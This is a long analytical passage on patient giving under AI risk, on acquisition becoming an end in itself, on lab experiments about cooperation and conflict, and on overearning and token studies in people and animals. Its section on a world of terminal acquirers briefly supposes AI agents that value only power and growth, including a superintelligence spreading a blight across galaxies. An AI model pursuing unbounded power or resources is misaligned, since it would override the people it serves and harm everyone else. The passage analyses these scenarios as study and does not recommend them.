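Suppose a donor thinks there is a 5% chance each year that advanced AI will destroy civilisation or make old fortunes useless. If she also expects a 2% annual risk that her fund fails for ordinary reasons and a 2% annual fall in what a pound achieves, the fund must earn about 9.6% a year for waiting to be worthwhile. If it earns only 5%, she should give now.

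AI could also raise returns if it replaced most human labour, as in Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. At a return of 20% a year, the same donor would do better to wait, despite the extra risk. In that economy, a donor with no capital would have little influence. The advice therefore depends on whether fast AI progress would leave her with a larger, usable fortune or with none.

Trammell's model helps with the hardest case, a donor who wants to prevent human extinction. In one of its examples, money reduces the risk of catastrophe at the time when the donor spends it. If a pound spent now buys more safety than its invested value would buy at any later date, patient and impatient donors both prefer to spend now. If the danger will remain in fifty years and be no harder to reduce, the patient donor can let others spend first. A donor who expects the decisive years of AI development to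 come soon should therefore spend within those years, however patient she is.

A donor may still gain by waiting for part of that time. At a 5% return and a 2% yearly risk, waiting five years raises the average value of her fund by about 15%. This is worthwhile only if good projects become scarcer by less than about 2.8% a year. She can also buy shares in AI companies, so that her fund is largest in the futures where AI advances fastest and its dangers are most pressing. This works only if those companies prosper in the dangerous futures and she can sell the shares and spend the money in time to help.

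## What is lost when acquisition becomes an end

Suppose the trustees of a patient foundation stop waiting for the right moment to give and come to care only about the size of the fund. Most people would feel that something had gone wrong. Philosophers disagree about what, and some think that nothing has necessarily gone wrong.

### Mill's defence of loving money

In *Utilitarianism*, published in the 1860s, John Stuart Mill argues that happiness, by which he means pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. Misers look like a counterexample, because they want money more than the pleasures it buys. Mill says money is at first no more appealing than "any heap of glittering pebbles". But people associate it so strongly with what it buys that they come to enjoy owning it, and the wish to own it can keep growing even as the wish to spend it fades. Owning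 money has then become part of their happiness, as music and health are. Mill thinks the love of virtue begins in the same way, and that life would be poor if people couldn't acquire new pleasures in this way.

On Mill's view, nothing is lost merely because a means has become an end. But the love of money, power or fame can make someone a danger to others, so he approves of it only until it does more harm than good to the general happiness.

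G. E. Moore ridiculed this argument in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that coins are not feelings, so they can't be part of happiness if happiness is pleasure. He also accused Mill of confusing what people want with what is worth wanting. A defender can reply that the miser's pleasure in owning the coins is a feeling and can be part of his happiness. This saves the argument only for hoards that still please their owners. Mill describes people who go on doing from habit what they once did from desire, and writes that a result of habit "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good".

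Another defence is that achievement, exploration or power is good in itself, whether or not anyone enjoys it. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) offers good examples, although the psychologist Gordon Allport was explaining motives and did not claim that they were good. He argues that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then stop depending on them, as a tree stops depending on its seed. A miser who learned thrift in poverty grows more miserly long after the poverty has ended. But a good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work loses him money, and Louis Pasteur forgot about food, sleep and family during his research. A mother who at first looks after her baby only because she fears the neighbours' gossip may come to love the child, and may still love him when he is grown up and a disgrace to her.

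Nobody would want the mother to go back to her original motives, so a means becoming an end is not in itself a loss. The change also doesn't always lead people to acquire more. The workman earns less because of it, and Allport describes businessmen who work themselves back into poverty for the sake of their plans. So if something is lost when people come to want wealth for its own sake, the reason must be specific to wealth.

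### No point at which there is enough

Aristotle gave the oldest explanation in the *Politics*, in the fourth century BC. He thinks of wealth as a set of tools for running a household or a state, and no craft needs an unlimited number of tools. A shoemaker, for example, needs only a few good knives. But every craft pursues its end without limit, as doctors never decide that there is enough health. So when people make wealth their end, they have no point at which to stop. Aristotle thinks people slip from treating wealth as a tool to treating it as an end because both involve the same property, and because they care about living rather than living well.

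By Aristotle's reasoning, though, wealth isn't the only end that lacks a limit. Suppose three people each start with £100,000 and earn 5% a year. One wants to build a £50 million hospital and has enough after about 127 years. Another wants to build as many hospitals as possible, and the third is a miser who wants as much money as possible, so neither ever has enough. Aristotle's complaint applies to the generous builder as much as to the miser, but not to somebody who wanted exactly £1 million for its own sake, because he could stop once he had it.

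Mill's defence works well against this loss. People who love music never have enough of it either, and few people think they are worse off for it. People who value exploration would say the same of a climber who looks for another mountain after each summit. Wanting more is not a loss in itself, though an unlimited desire does harm when it pushes out a person's other desires or makes him a threat to others.

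In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguishes needs that people feel whatever their neighbours have, such as hunger, from needs that they satisfy only by having more than their neighbours. Desire for wealth is harder to defend when it comes from the second kind of need, which, unlike the first, may have no limit because it rises with everyone's standard of living. If ten neighbours all want the largest house in the street, nine will be disappointed however large the houses become.

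A race for power over other people may add nothing to the total amount of power, even if power is good in itself, because when one state gains power over another, the other loses some. Achievement is different, since one person's success doesn't usually make anyone else's less impressive.

### Nothing spent on anyone

Aristotle mentions Midas, who starved because everything in front of him turned to gold. The philosopher Scott Meikle quotes a related remark from Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, that wealth consists in using things rather than owning them. On that view, a hoard that nobody will use is hardly wealth.

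Keynes distinguishes the love of money as a possession, which he calls "a somewhat disgusting morbidity", from the love of money as a means to enjoying life. He also criticises people who always push their enjoyment into the future. Such a person, he says, doesn't love his cat, only his cat's kittens, and in truth only the kittens' kittens. He borrows an example from Lewis Carroll's *Sylvie and Bruno*, in which a tailor comes every year to collect a debt. The debtor offers to double the sum if the tailor waits another year, and the tailor always agrees, so he is never paid.

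The tailor wants to spend his money and the founder wants to build her hospital, but each always does better by waiting another year, so nobody ever benefits. This loss can therefore occur without any change in what a person wants. Keynes makes an exception for saving for others, which he thinks will remain reasonable after saving for oneself no longer is. The exception covers the founder only if she eventually builds something.

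The miser does benefit from his own hoard, as Mill could point out, but his pleasure is unlikely to grow as fast as his fortune. The miser in the first section starts with £100,000 and holds about £1.7 billion after 200 years. He will hardly be 17,000 times as happy, and the money would pay for 34 of the £50 million hospitals. Hoarding it is therefore a large loss by Mill's own standard, the general happiness.

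However, banks lend out the money people save, and borrowers use it to open shops and build factories. Keynes thought this so important that he wanted society to tolerate avarice for at least another hundred years. He expected saving and new technology to make people in the richer countries between four and eight times better off by 2030. One of his examples is the treasure that Francis Drake stole from Spain in 1580. Queen Elizabeth invested about £40,000 of it, and Keynes reckoned that this sum, growing at 3.25% a year, would by 1930 have matched all of Britain's foreign investments, about £4 billion. (At that rate it would have reached about £2.9 billion.) The investments earned 6.5% a year, but the British spent half of the income.

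A miser's savings can therefore help many people, as long as somebody else is spending. If everyone were a miser, the new bakeries would have no customers, and banks could lend only to people who built things in order to build more. A locust doesn't help others even when they are spending, because it burns what it gathers.

On the achievement view, a difficult climb can be admirable even if it benefits no one, but leaving money to earn interest is not difficult. A hoard is easier to defend as a form of power. In *Philosophy of Money* (1900), the German sociologist Georg Simmel compares money to power, because both store up a future that their owner can look forward to. He thinks some misers enjoy this anticipation so much that spending the money would spoil it. Whether this justifies hoarding depends on why power is good. If its value lies in what people can do with it, someone who never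 uses it gets as little from it as a pianist who never plays gets from being able to play.

### No reason to agree to stop

When acquisition becomes an end, any basis for agreement is lost, and other people bear most of that loss. Rivals can bargain with a founder by offering hospitals, but they have little to offer a miser and nothing to offer a locust. The miser may be perfectly happy, but that doesn't make up for what his rivals lose.

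Mill's limit applies here because an acquirer who won't stop can harm the general happiness far more than his own pleasure adds to it. But the limit protects people only if somebody can enforce it. Mill was writing about individuals in a society with laws and police. If one acquirer became stronger than everybody else put together, the others could agree that he had passed the limit and still be unable to stop him.

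The loss comes in degrees, since a man who loves money and also loves his daughter still has an attachment that others can appeal to. Simmel thinks that money tends to weaken such attachments, because people who want money above all start to treat wisdom, art, beauty and love as ways of getting it. Aristotle similarly complained that some people turn courage and medicine into ways of making money, though courage is for facing danger and medicine is for health.

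People who value achievement or exploration can agree more easily than people who want power over everyone else, because two rivals can't both have that power. Two explorers can take different mountains, and each can enjoy reading what the other found. They would also object to expansionist agents burning a galaxy before anyone had mapped it.

### A change that nobody notices

Simmel explains, and partly defends, people's tendency to lose sight of their ends. Attention is limited, so people work best when they treat the next step as if it were the goal. A bricklayer building a hospital would lay bricks badly if he thought about its future patients all day. Simmel doubts that humans would have got beyond the simplest tasks if they had kept their final purposes constantly in mind. But he thinks that as the steps multiply, people can stop being aware of those purposes altogether.

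People can forget a purpose without abandoning it. Simmel notes that a purpose can go on guiding what people do after they have stopped thinking about it. Suppose two treasurers of a hospital fund have not thought about patients for years. On the date the founder set for building, one signs the cheque and the other finds a reason to wait. The second might not have known until then that his aim had changed.

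Disappointment sometimes shows people that they have mistaken money for an end. Simmel says that someone who longs for wealth, expecting happiness from it, is bitterly disappointed once he has it, because he discovers that money is only a means. A confirmed miser is never disappointed in this way, because he expects nothing from money except to own it, and money has no hidden qualities that could let him down. People therefore stop getting this warning at about the time when treating money as an end becomes permanent.

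Simmel's view is awkward for the strategy-stealing assumption. If he is right, people with good aims will compete best when they concentrate entirely on gathering resources, which is also when they are least likely to notice that gathering has become their aim.

Whether an unnoticed change is bad depends on what it replaces and who was relying on the old aim. Allport says that people often find they have "lost allegiance to their original aims" because they prefer the ways of achieving them, and his example of the mother shows that this can be an improvement. But the hospital's future patients lose their hospital however contented the treasurer is, and Mill's defence covers only the treasurer's contentment. It also doesn't protect him against going further, since he has to notice what he is doing before he can ask whether it harms others. The achievement view is stricter. Achieving something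 usually means doing what one set out to do, so a founder whose fund becomes the largest in the world but never builds a hospital has failed.

### What a world of terminal acquirers would contain

If every agent came to value only growth and power, anything else of value could survive only where it was useful. Carlsmith imagines constant selection for agents that value whatever serves their long-term power and growth. He thinks the result may be less bleak than the worthless world people often expect, in which one efficient strategy has spread everywhere and no consciousness or joy remains.

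Intelligence looks fairly secure. Locusts would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit clever rivals, so learning and technology would probably continue. An audience member suggested that a superintelligence might release a blight in each galaxy it reached. Carlsmith thought this was possible, but he expected a mindless blight would probably lose if there were plenty of clever competitors.

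For other goods, he describes a worry that two things which usually go together will stop doing so if competition rewards only one of them. How far they diverge depends on why they went together. Suppose power and joy vary among a million kinds of mind, each following a normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. If competition picks the most powerful kind, the winner will on average be 4.9 standard deviations above the mean in power and 3.9 above it in joy. Selection among existing minds could therefore leave a great deal of joy. Minds that can redesign themselves are more worrying. If joy uses even 0.1% of a mind's resources and the mind works equally well without it, versions that remove it will slowly take over. Removing joy gives no such advantage if it is part of how the mind works.

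Nobody knows whether selection would preserve consciousness. Carlsmith suggests that consciousness might come with any mind that can examine itself and model itself and the world. In that case, expansionist agents would be conscious, because those abilities are useful. If consciousness depends instead on some peculiarity of human and animal brains, selection might remove it, as in Bostrom's scenario of the Mindless Outsourcers.

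To feel joy in growing, locusts would have to be conscious and also enjoy getting what they want. Mill thought that wanting something and finding it pleasant are the same psychological fact. If he was right, any conscious locust would enjoy growing. Robson and Samuelson's work on why people expect more satisfaction than they get gives a reason to doubt Mill's view, and Carlsmith finds the case for pleasure "a little tougher" than the case for consciousness. Most locusts might also fail to get what they want, like most of the seeds in Hanson's race to the frontier.

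If consciousness survives, suffering may too. Pain teaches animals to avoid injury, and something like it could remain useful to competing agents. Carlsmith mentions that a world of locusts might be actively bad, and he expects it to contain wars. So if we learned that consciousness is hard to remove, such a world would matter more, but it would not necessarily be good.

Cooperation depends much less on these questions, because agents can gain by working together whether or not they feel anything. But they would have a reason to cooperate only with those who could help or harm them, so Carlsmith doesn't expect such cooperation to produce kindness to the weak. Locusts might look after their young, who will grow up to be useful, but they would have no reason to protect the old, the injured or other species. This holds even if locusts are conscious, though how bad this neglect would be depends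 on whether the weak can suffer.

Carlsmith also doubts that competition would produce much beauty. Some people think beauty is just good design, as in a gazelle, and would expect plenty of it. He replies that missiles aren't very beautiful and that factories are only okay. If beauty matters because somebody experiences it, its value in such a world also depends on whether anyone there is conscious.

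Variety might survive better than some other things humans value. A universe of paperclips seems terrible partly because it is all the same, while a world of locusts might look more like an ecosystem, with strategies that keep changing. Carlsmith doubts that agents can be ranked from most to least competitive, which suggests that no single design would win everywhere. But competition might instead produce endless copies of one highly efficient strategy.

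Such a world has more value on the achievement view than on Mill's, since its inhabitants would cross galaxies and master difficult sciences. Some people think an achievement counts only if somebody is aware of it, so for them this value also depends on consciousness. Others would count achievements even in a world of unconscious machines. That disagreement is about values, so a complete theory of consciousness would not settle it.

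A few writers have believed that goodness and power fully coincide. Carlsmith's example is the French priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who saw evolution as moving towards union with God and, in Carlsmith's retelling, dismissed the danger of an asteroid because God intends humanity to reach that union. Carlsmith disagrees. He compares a world of locusts to nature today, which has good and bad sides, but he thinks a terrible result is plausible enough that nobody should simply let such a world come about.

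## Experiments on long horizons and cooperation

Under the folk theorem, patient players can cooperate, but they can also cheat each other forever, and in some models of war patience makes them fight. Economists have tested both kinds of theory in the laboratory by letting chance decide whether a game continues. If two players have a 3/4 chance of playing another round, that round should count for three-quarters as much as the present one, as it would with a discount factor of 0.75. Researchers can therefore give players a longer horizon by raising the odds of another round.

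### Rolling a die for the future

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, play prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round, one student rolled a four-sided die in front of everyone to decide whether the pairs would continue. The chance of another round was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, depending on the game. Nobody met the same partner in more than one game.

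Once the students had played a few games, they cooperated 9% of the time when there was no second round, 27% when the chance of another was 1/2, and 38% when it was 3/4. But a higher chance also means more rounds on average, and people might cooperate more in longer games. To rule this out, other students played games of exactly one, two or four rounds, the same average lengths as the games with dice. As theory predicts, a known last round reduced cooperation. In the four-round games, cooperation fell from 35% in the first round to 11% in the last, while in the games with a 3/4 chance, it started at 46% and was still 35% in the fourth round.

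The payoffs mattered too. Dal Bó used two sets, and the theory of repeated games gives a minimum discount factor for cooperation to last of 0.54 under the first and 0.45 under the second. With a 1/2 chance of another round, mutual cooperation could therefore last only under the second set. Both partners cooperated in 19% of rounds under the second set and 3% under the first.

The die changed how long the players could expect to keep playing, but not how patient they were. Dal Bó disregards their discount rates because the rounds followed one another quickly and the students collected their money at the end of the session. His experiment is good evidence that a longer future causes more cooperation, because the odds of continuing did not depend on who the students were. It doesn't show whether people who are patient by temperament cooperate more than impatient people, who may also differ from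 them in trust, wealth or education.

### What practice changes

Earlier experiments had found weaker effects. In 1978, the economist Alvin Roth and his colleague Keith Murnighan raised the chance of another round from about 0.1 to about 0.9, and cooperation in the first round rose only from 19% to 36%. In a follow-up, it rose and then fell as the chance increased. Their subjects played against a programmed strategy and played only one game at each probability.

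Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, attribute the difference to experience. They pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 players and 157,170 choices. Almost three-quarters of the players came from papers that Dal Bó, Fréchette or both had co-written, but the main results also hold in the other researchers' data. The table shows their estimates of how often players would cooperate in the first round of a game with the 1978 payoffs.

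| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners barely respond to how long a game is likely to last. By the fifteenth game, players cooperate four times as often in the games with the longest expected length as in those with the shortest, partly because they have learned to cheat when a game will probably end soon. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's own experiment, each person played between 23 and 77 repeated games, and cooperation also fell with experience wherever the payoffs made it impossible to sustain.

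Players also learn from earlier games what to expect of new partners. In the pooled data, someone whose last partner opened by cooperating is 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next partner, and someone whose last game lasted ten rounds longer is about six points more likely to cooperate. In Dal Bó's experiment, students with a 1/2 chance of another round cooperated 38% of the time if they had just played games with a 3/4 chance, and 15% if they had just played games with no chance of another round. Both groups had the same incentives, so the difference came from what they were used to.

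This makes the results harder to apply to the contests in the earlier sections. Great powers get few chances to practice, and settlers would race for the distant galaxies only once. Both cases may be closer to the first column of the table, where a long future adds 14 points to cooperation, than to the last, where it adds 61. But powers that have already kept the peace for a long time might carry that habit into a new contest, as the students did.

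### When players could cooperate but don't

Across the pooled experiments, 49% of players cooperated in the first round of their seventh game when cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 14% when it wasn't. So about half defected at the start even when a better outcome was available to both players. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that the evidence contradicts economists' common assumption that players will reach the best outcome they can sustain.

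One reason is that a player who cooperates risks meeting a cheat. The threshold formula ignores this risk, because it assumes that the other side starts by cooperating. Suppose a state thinks its neighbour will either play grim trigger or always break the agreement. Using the labels from the earlier dilemma, keeping the agreement is the better choice if the probability that the neighbour is trustworthy is at least

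$$q = \frac{L}{L+G}, \qquad L = P - S, \qquad G = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}(R-P) - (T-R).$$

Here $L$ is what the state loses by trusting a cheat for one round, and $G$ is what it gains by trusting a trustworthy neighbour instead of cheating. With the payoffs in that example (5, 3, 1 and 0) and a discount factor of 0.75, $L$ is 1 and $G$ is 4, so the state needs to be only 20% sure that its neighbour is trustworthy.

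In some of the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, trust was much riskier. The table shows three of these, and in all three the future was long enough to sustain cooperation.

| Chance of another round | How sure a player must be of the other | Players who cooperated at the start of the seventh game |
|---|---|---|
| 7/8 | 5% | 86% |
| 7/8 | 35% | About a third |
| 3/4 | 80% | Very few |

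The last experiment used the two states' payoffs on a different scale, except that a player who trusted a cheat lost 16 points instead of 1. The larger loss hardly affects a pair who already trust each other, and it doesn't change the minimum discount factor, but almost nobody was willing to go first.

Patient players need less trust in each other to cooperate, because $G$ grows with the discount factor. If the two states faced a loss of 16 points and rounds lasted a year, a state that discounted the future at 3% a year would need to be 20% sure that its neighbour would cooperate, while one that discounted at 1% would need to be only 7% sure. By this calculation, very patient agents should find it easier to cooperate than any group of students has.

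A study by Dal Bó and Fréchette provides some direct evidence for this at longer horizons. They asked players to specify in advance how they would respond to each possible situation. The payoffs strongly rewarded cheating, so cooperation could last only with a discount factor of at least 0.72. When the chance of another round was 0.75, just above that minimum, 47% of the plans were to cheat in every round. That share was 14% at 0.9 and 22% at 0.95. Many of the other plans were versions of grim trigger, or of tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move.

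The calculation assumes that a state that trusts the wrong neighbour loses some points and can defend itself in the next round. If the neighbour could conquer it instead, there would be no next round, and a patient state would risk far more by trusting anyone.

### When a longer future brings more fighting

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested a game of this kind with 72 students in the same laboratory, using the same chances of another round as Dal Bó. Two players compete for a prize of 100 points a round, and each spends 30 points on arms. If both choose to "split", they share the prize and keep buying arms in every round, which leaves each with 20 points a round. If either chooses to "flip", they fight, which destroys 30 points of the first round's prize, and a random draw picks the winner. The winner takes the whole prize in every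 later round and no longer needs arms, while the loser gets nothing.

Fighting therefore brings each player fewer points in the first round, an average of 5 instead of 20, but more in every later round, an average of 50 instead of 20. Over the whole game, peace brings an average of 20 points and war 5 if there is no second round, 40 and 55 if each round has a 1/2 chance of being followed by another, and 80 and 155 if that chance is 3/4.

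| Chance of another round | Dal Bó: choices to cooperate | McBride and Skaperdas: choices to fight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 27% |
| 1/2 | 27% | 63% |
| 3/4 | 38% | 66% |

A longer future made students more cooperative in one game and more likely to fight in the other. Only 8% of pairs stayed at peace when the chance of another round was 3/4, compared with 51% when there was no second round, because one player was enough to start a fight. More than half of the students followed the predicted pattern exactly, fighting more often at both longer horizons than in the single-round game. McBride and Skaperdas also cite an earlier experiment on the problem Powell described, in which one side expects to grow weaker. It too found more conflict when the future mattered more.

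About a third of choices at the longest horizon were still for peace, although fighting would have nearly doubled the average payoff. Some students may have disliked the risk of ending up with nothing, like the cautious power in the theory of war, and some may have disliked taking everything from a partner. But 27% chose to fight when there was no second round and fighting could only lower their average earnings, which suggests that some players were confused or enjoyed the gamble.

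The students could not build trust, because each pair made a single choice that applied to all later rounds, so nobody could retaliate, make amends or agree to disarm. If neither player had needed arms, peace would have been worth 15 points more than war at every horizon (200 against 185 at the longest), so the cost of staying armed accounts for the whole effect.

McBride and Skaperdas say the effect depends on two conditions, both of which they consider common. Winning a fight must change the two sides' future strength more than a settlement would, and the two sides must be unable to make binding agreements about arms. McBride and Skaperdas also expect people who value the future highly to have more reason to build courts and other institutions that could enforce such agreements. Their experiment did not include these institutions. In *Why Go to Court?*, McBride, Skaperdas and Tsai (2014)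 apply a related model to lawsuits. They argue that going to court can be rational even when both sides have all the relevant information and a settlement would avoid the costs and risks of a trial.

### How much a war destroys

In McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, a war did the same modest damage however heavily armed the players were, and the prize recovered fully by the next round. Smith, Houser and colleagues changed this in *The Costs of Conflict*, with 108 students at George Mason University. Each player bought between zero and five units of arms and saw how many the other had bought. Then both chose whether to share a prize of 100 experimental dollars a round or fight over it. Arms determined how much of the prize each player got if they shared it, and each player's chance of winning if they fought. The chance of another round was always 3/4.

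Fighting permanently destroyed part of the prize. In some games, it destroyed 10 dollars for each unit of arms that either player had bought. In others, it destroyed 10 dollars in total, however many units they had bought. Arms cost either 10 or 30 dollars a unit.

| Price of arms | Damage grows with arms | Damage is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars a unit | 37.5% chose to fight | 72% chose to fight |
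| 30 dollars a unit | 55% chose to fight | 69% chose to fight |

When arms were cheap, players were about half as likely to fight if more arms meant more damage. When damage grew with arms, players also fought less if arms were cheaper. Players who share the prize must pay for their arms in every round, while those who fight pay only once, so expensive arms make peace less attractive. The models in the theory section suggest that patient rivals arm more heavily. This experiment suggests that the extra arms might sometimes deter them from fighting, if the damage is large and lasting.

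Smith and colleagues didn't vary the length of the future, but its effect can be calculated from their payoffs. Suppose both players have bought two units of cheap arms and damage grows with arms. Peace is then worth 20 dollars more to each of them than war, whether they expect four rounds or four hundred, because war would destroy as much of the prize in each later round as the two of them spend on arms in peacetime. At 30 dollars a unit, arms cost more than war would destroy in each later round, so war becomes more attractive as the game gets longer. The two great powers in the earlier example were in the same position, since they spent twice as much on deterrence each year as a war would have destroyed.

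A patient agent therefore has one long-term reason to go to war and one to avoid it. Victory would save it the cost of deterrence in every later year, but the destruction could last just as long. If a war between civilisations permanently ruined stars or planets, the second reason would be much stronger. Smith and colleagues also describe an experiment in which players cooperated more when the loser could destroy the prize before the winner took it. Ćirković thinks losing defenders in space could do the same.

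There are two reasons to be cautious about the study. The experimenters rounded players' losses in a game up to zero, which may have encouraged gambling. This happened in roughly 30% of cases when arms were expensive. Smith and colleagues also write that when damage was fixed, each extra unit of arms raised the probability of conflict by nearly 50%, but that figure is a raw coefficient from their statistical model. The effect on probability that they report beside it is less than two percentage points.

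### From four rounds to a century

The games in these experiments are short. A 3/4 chance of another round gives an average game of four rounds. If each round stood for a year, that would correspond to a discount rate of 33% a year. The highest chance of another round in the pooled data, 0.95, corresponds to about 5%, and only 36 people played with it. A state that discounted at 1% would face the equivalent of a 0.99 chance and an average game of 100 rounds. No game in the pooled data lasted more than 69 rounds.

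Within the tested range, the effects go in the direction theory predicts. It seems reasonable to expect that even longer horizons would further increase cooperation where the parties can retaliate, and further increase fighting where victory is permanent and keeping the peace takes a lot of resources. The size of either increase is uncertain, because the response to a longer future depended heavily on practice, the payoffs and what the group was used to.

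The experiments also leave out selection. In Dal Bó's games, students who earned more than their partners still started the next game on equal terms. In the long run, patient agents would keep their gains, so small differences would compound. McBride and Skaperdas let the winner of a fight keep the prize, but only until the end of that game. To test whether cooperative patient agents keep their share, an experiment would have to let players carry wealth from game to game, and ideally pass it on to successors who might have different goals.

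The players also all competed for the same thing, money, and the experimenters set its value, so nobody could make a deal like trading hospitals for nature reserves. There were no locusts, and the software stopped anyone from taking more than the rules allowed. Players who did badly still received at least a show-up fee, and nobody could lose a country or a life.

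## Experiments on means that become ends

The students in those games collected points to exchange for money. Other experimenters have studied what people, animals and AI systems do when the thing they collect stops being useful. Mill and Allport argued from everyday cases that a means can become an end. Experimenters can test this in a laboratory by making every extra unit worthless and seeing who keeps collecting.

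### More chocolate than anyone wanted

Overearning means giving up leisure to earn more than one needs. It is hard to identify in ordinary life, because someone who works late may be saving for retirement, for emergencies or for her children. Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Overearning*, designed an experiment that removed all these reasons.

According to the description of the method quoted in MindBlog (2013), each participant sat at a computer with a headset on for two five-minute phases. In the first phase, participants could relax to piano music, which represented leisure, or press a key to interrupt it with a brief, unpleasant noise, which represented work. They earned a chocolate after a set number of noises, and the computer displayed their total. In the second phase they could eat what they had earned, but they knew from the start that they couldn't take any leftovers home.

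Some participants earned a chocolate for every 20 noises, and others earned one for every 120. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) gives the average earnings, and the other columns are calculated from those.

| Noises per chocolate | Chocolates earned | Noises this took | Noises needed for four chocolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.7 | 214 | 80 |
| 120 | 2.5 | 300 | 480 |

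The high earners ate only 4.3 chocolates, so about 60% of their work earned chocolate that nobody ate. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* describes a check on whether they wanted more but were too polite to eat it. The researchers explained the procedure to a separate group and asked how many chocolates would satisfy them, and the most favourable number was four.

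Hsee and colleagues attribute the surplus to "mindless accumulation", a tendency to work until tired instead of until one has enough. They report that people worked about the same amount at both rates of pay. The averages fit this only loosely, since the low earners heard about 1.4 times as many noises as the high earners, but they would have heard six times as many if everyone had aimed for four chocolates.

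A second experiment tested whether thinking ahead would help. Participants earned jokes instead of chocolates and had to sit through all of them in three minutes, so earning too many left too little time to enjoy each one. The best number was 6.6 on average, which allows about 27 seconds a joke. Participants who simply started working earned 11.3, or one every 16 seconds. Those whom the researchers first asked how many jokes they wanted earned 6.9 and were significantly happier at the end.

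In a third experiment, a chocolate took only ten noises. When some participants reached twelve chocolates, the computer told them that they had hit their limit. They could still listen to the noise, but they mostly went back to the music, which suggests that they hadn't been pressing the key for fun. Chuniversiteit, a site that summarises research, reports that people with the cap earned about nine chocolates on average and people without it earned fifteen, although both groups ate seven. The capped group rated themselves happier.

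One limit of these experiments is that giving people a key, a counter and five minutes with nothing else to do encourages them to press the key, whether or not they want chocolate. Aubrey Daniels' *Overearning another reason not to believe everything you read in the newspapers*, a consultancy's blog post, criticises the researchers for generalising far too much from a narrow task. Hsee told Chicago Booth Review that his team was claiming only that the result might apply directly to real life.

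Zeelenberg, Seuntjens and colleagues also found overearning, in *When enough is not enough*. It appeared in a paid laboratory task with 153 people and in another that they ran twice, first with 185 people and then with the 133 who came back. Overearning fell in the second session but did not disappear. Part of the drop could be due to differences between the people who came back and the 52 who didn't.

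People who measured as greedier in personality overearned more in both tasks. In a follow-up survey of 297 people, the greedier respondents did not mind the work any less, but they thought pursuing wealth was more important. A separate paper, *Mind over money* (2026), found that reminders of money also increase overearning, but the increase was smaller among people who had just done an eight-minute guided meditation.

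Most of Hsee's participants probably didn't want chocolate for its own sake, since a single question beforehand brought the number of jokes close to the ideal. They behaved like people who acquire things as a means to something else but had forgotten to check whether they had enough. The greedy people in the study by Zeelenberg and colleagues are closer to the miser, because they seem to value the pursuit itself.

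### Points that stand between effort and reward

Ten years earlier, Hsee had studied another way a means can mislead people. In *Medium Maximization* (2003), Hsee, Yu, Zhang and Zhang define a medium as something people receive for their effort that has no value in itself but that they can exchange for something they want. Money and loyalty points are examples.

In one of their experiments, people chose between a task of about six minutes that earned vanilla ice cream and one of about seven minutes that earned pistachio. Others faced the same choice, but the shorter task earned 60 points, which bought only vanilla, and the longer one earned 100, which bought pistachio. The points changed nothing about the work or the ice cream, but they made people more likely to choose the longer task, even though people generally preferred vanilla. Some may have taken the points as a hint that pistachio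 was worth more.

Hsee and his co-authors describe three illusions that a medium can create:

- *Advantage.* An option that earns more points looks better even when the prize is no better, as with the ice cream.
- *Certainty.* A guaranteed number of points feels safe even if the prize that the points will buy is uncertain.
- *Linearity.* Points can rise steadily with effort while the prizes add less and less. If every hour of work earns one meal voucher, the tenth voucher looks as good as the first, but nobody wants ten dinners in one evening.

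Long-term savers are exposed to all three. The hospital founder may feel certain about a balance of £2 billion without knowing what hospitals will cost when she builds. That balance will also look twice as good to her as £1 billion, even if the first billion would pay for all the hospitals her region needs. She can make these mistakes just by measuring her progress by her balance, even if she doesn't love money.

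### Chimpanzees, raccoons and rats

Animals can learn to work for tokens too. John Wolfe taught chimpanzees to put poker chips into a vending machine that gave them grapes (*Effectiveness of Token-Rewards for Chimpanzees*, 1936). They would then lift a weighted lever to earn chips almost as readily as for food, and they kept chips they couldn't use straight away.

The chips did not become ends, however. The chimpanzees preferred chips that bought grapes to similar ones that bought nothing. When one kind of chip bought food and another bought water, they tended to choose the food chips when hungry and the water chips when thirsty. They seem to have valued chips much as the couple in the first section valued their savings.

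Keller and Marian Breland, two psychologists who trained animals for shows and advertisements, described less sensible behaviour in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961). They rewarded a raccoon with food for dropping coins into a metal box. With one coin, it rubbed the coin against the inside of the box and pulled it out again before dropping it. With two coins, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together, "in a most miserly fashion", and the rubbing grew worse although it earned no food. The Brelands also trained pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank. Over weeks or months the pigs slowed down, repeatedly dropping the coins, tossing them in the air and pushing them along the ground with their snouts. One pig became so slow that it wasn't earning enough to eat.

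The Brelands attributed the raccoon's behavior to what they called instinctive drift. Raccoons rub and wash their food, and pigs root for theirs. Once the animals closely linked the coins with food, they began to treat the coins as food. They lost meals because of these inherited habits, and they showed no sign of wanting a larger stock of coins.

Later researchers separated the value of a cue from the value of the reward it signals. If a lever slides into a rat's cage a few seconds before food arrives in a tray, many rats learn to go to the tray and wait. Others go to the lever and lick and gnaw it, although this has no effect on the food. Psychologists call the first group goal-trackers and the second sign-trackers. Flagel and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, found that as sign-trackers learned, their release of dopamine, a brain chemical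 involved in motivation, shifted from the food to the lever. Goal-trackers learned equally well when the food was coming, but their dopamine release did not shift in this way.

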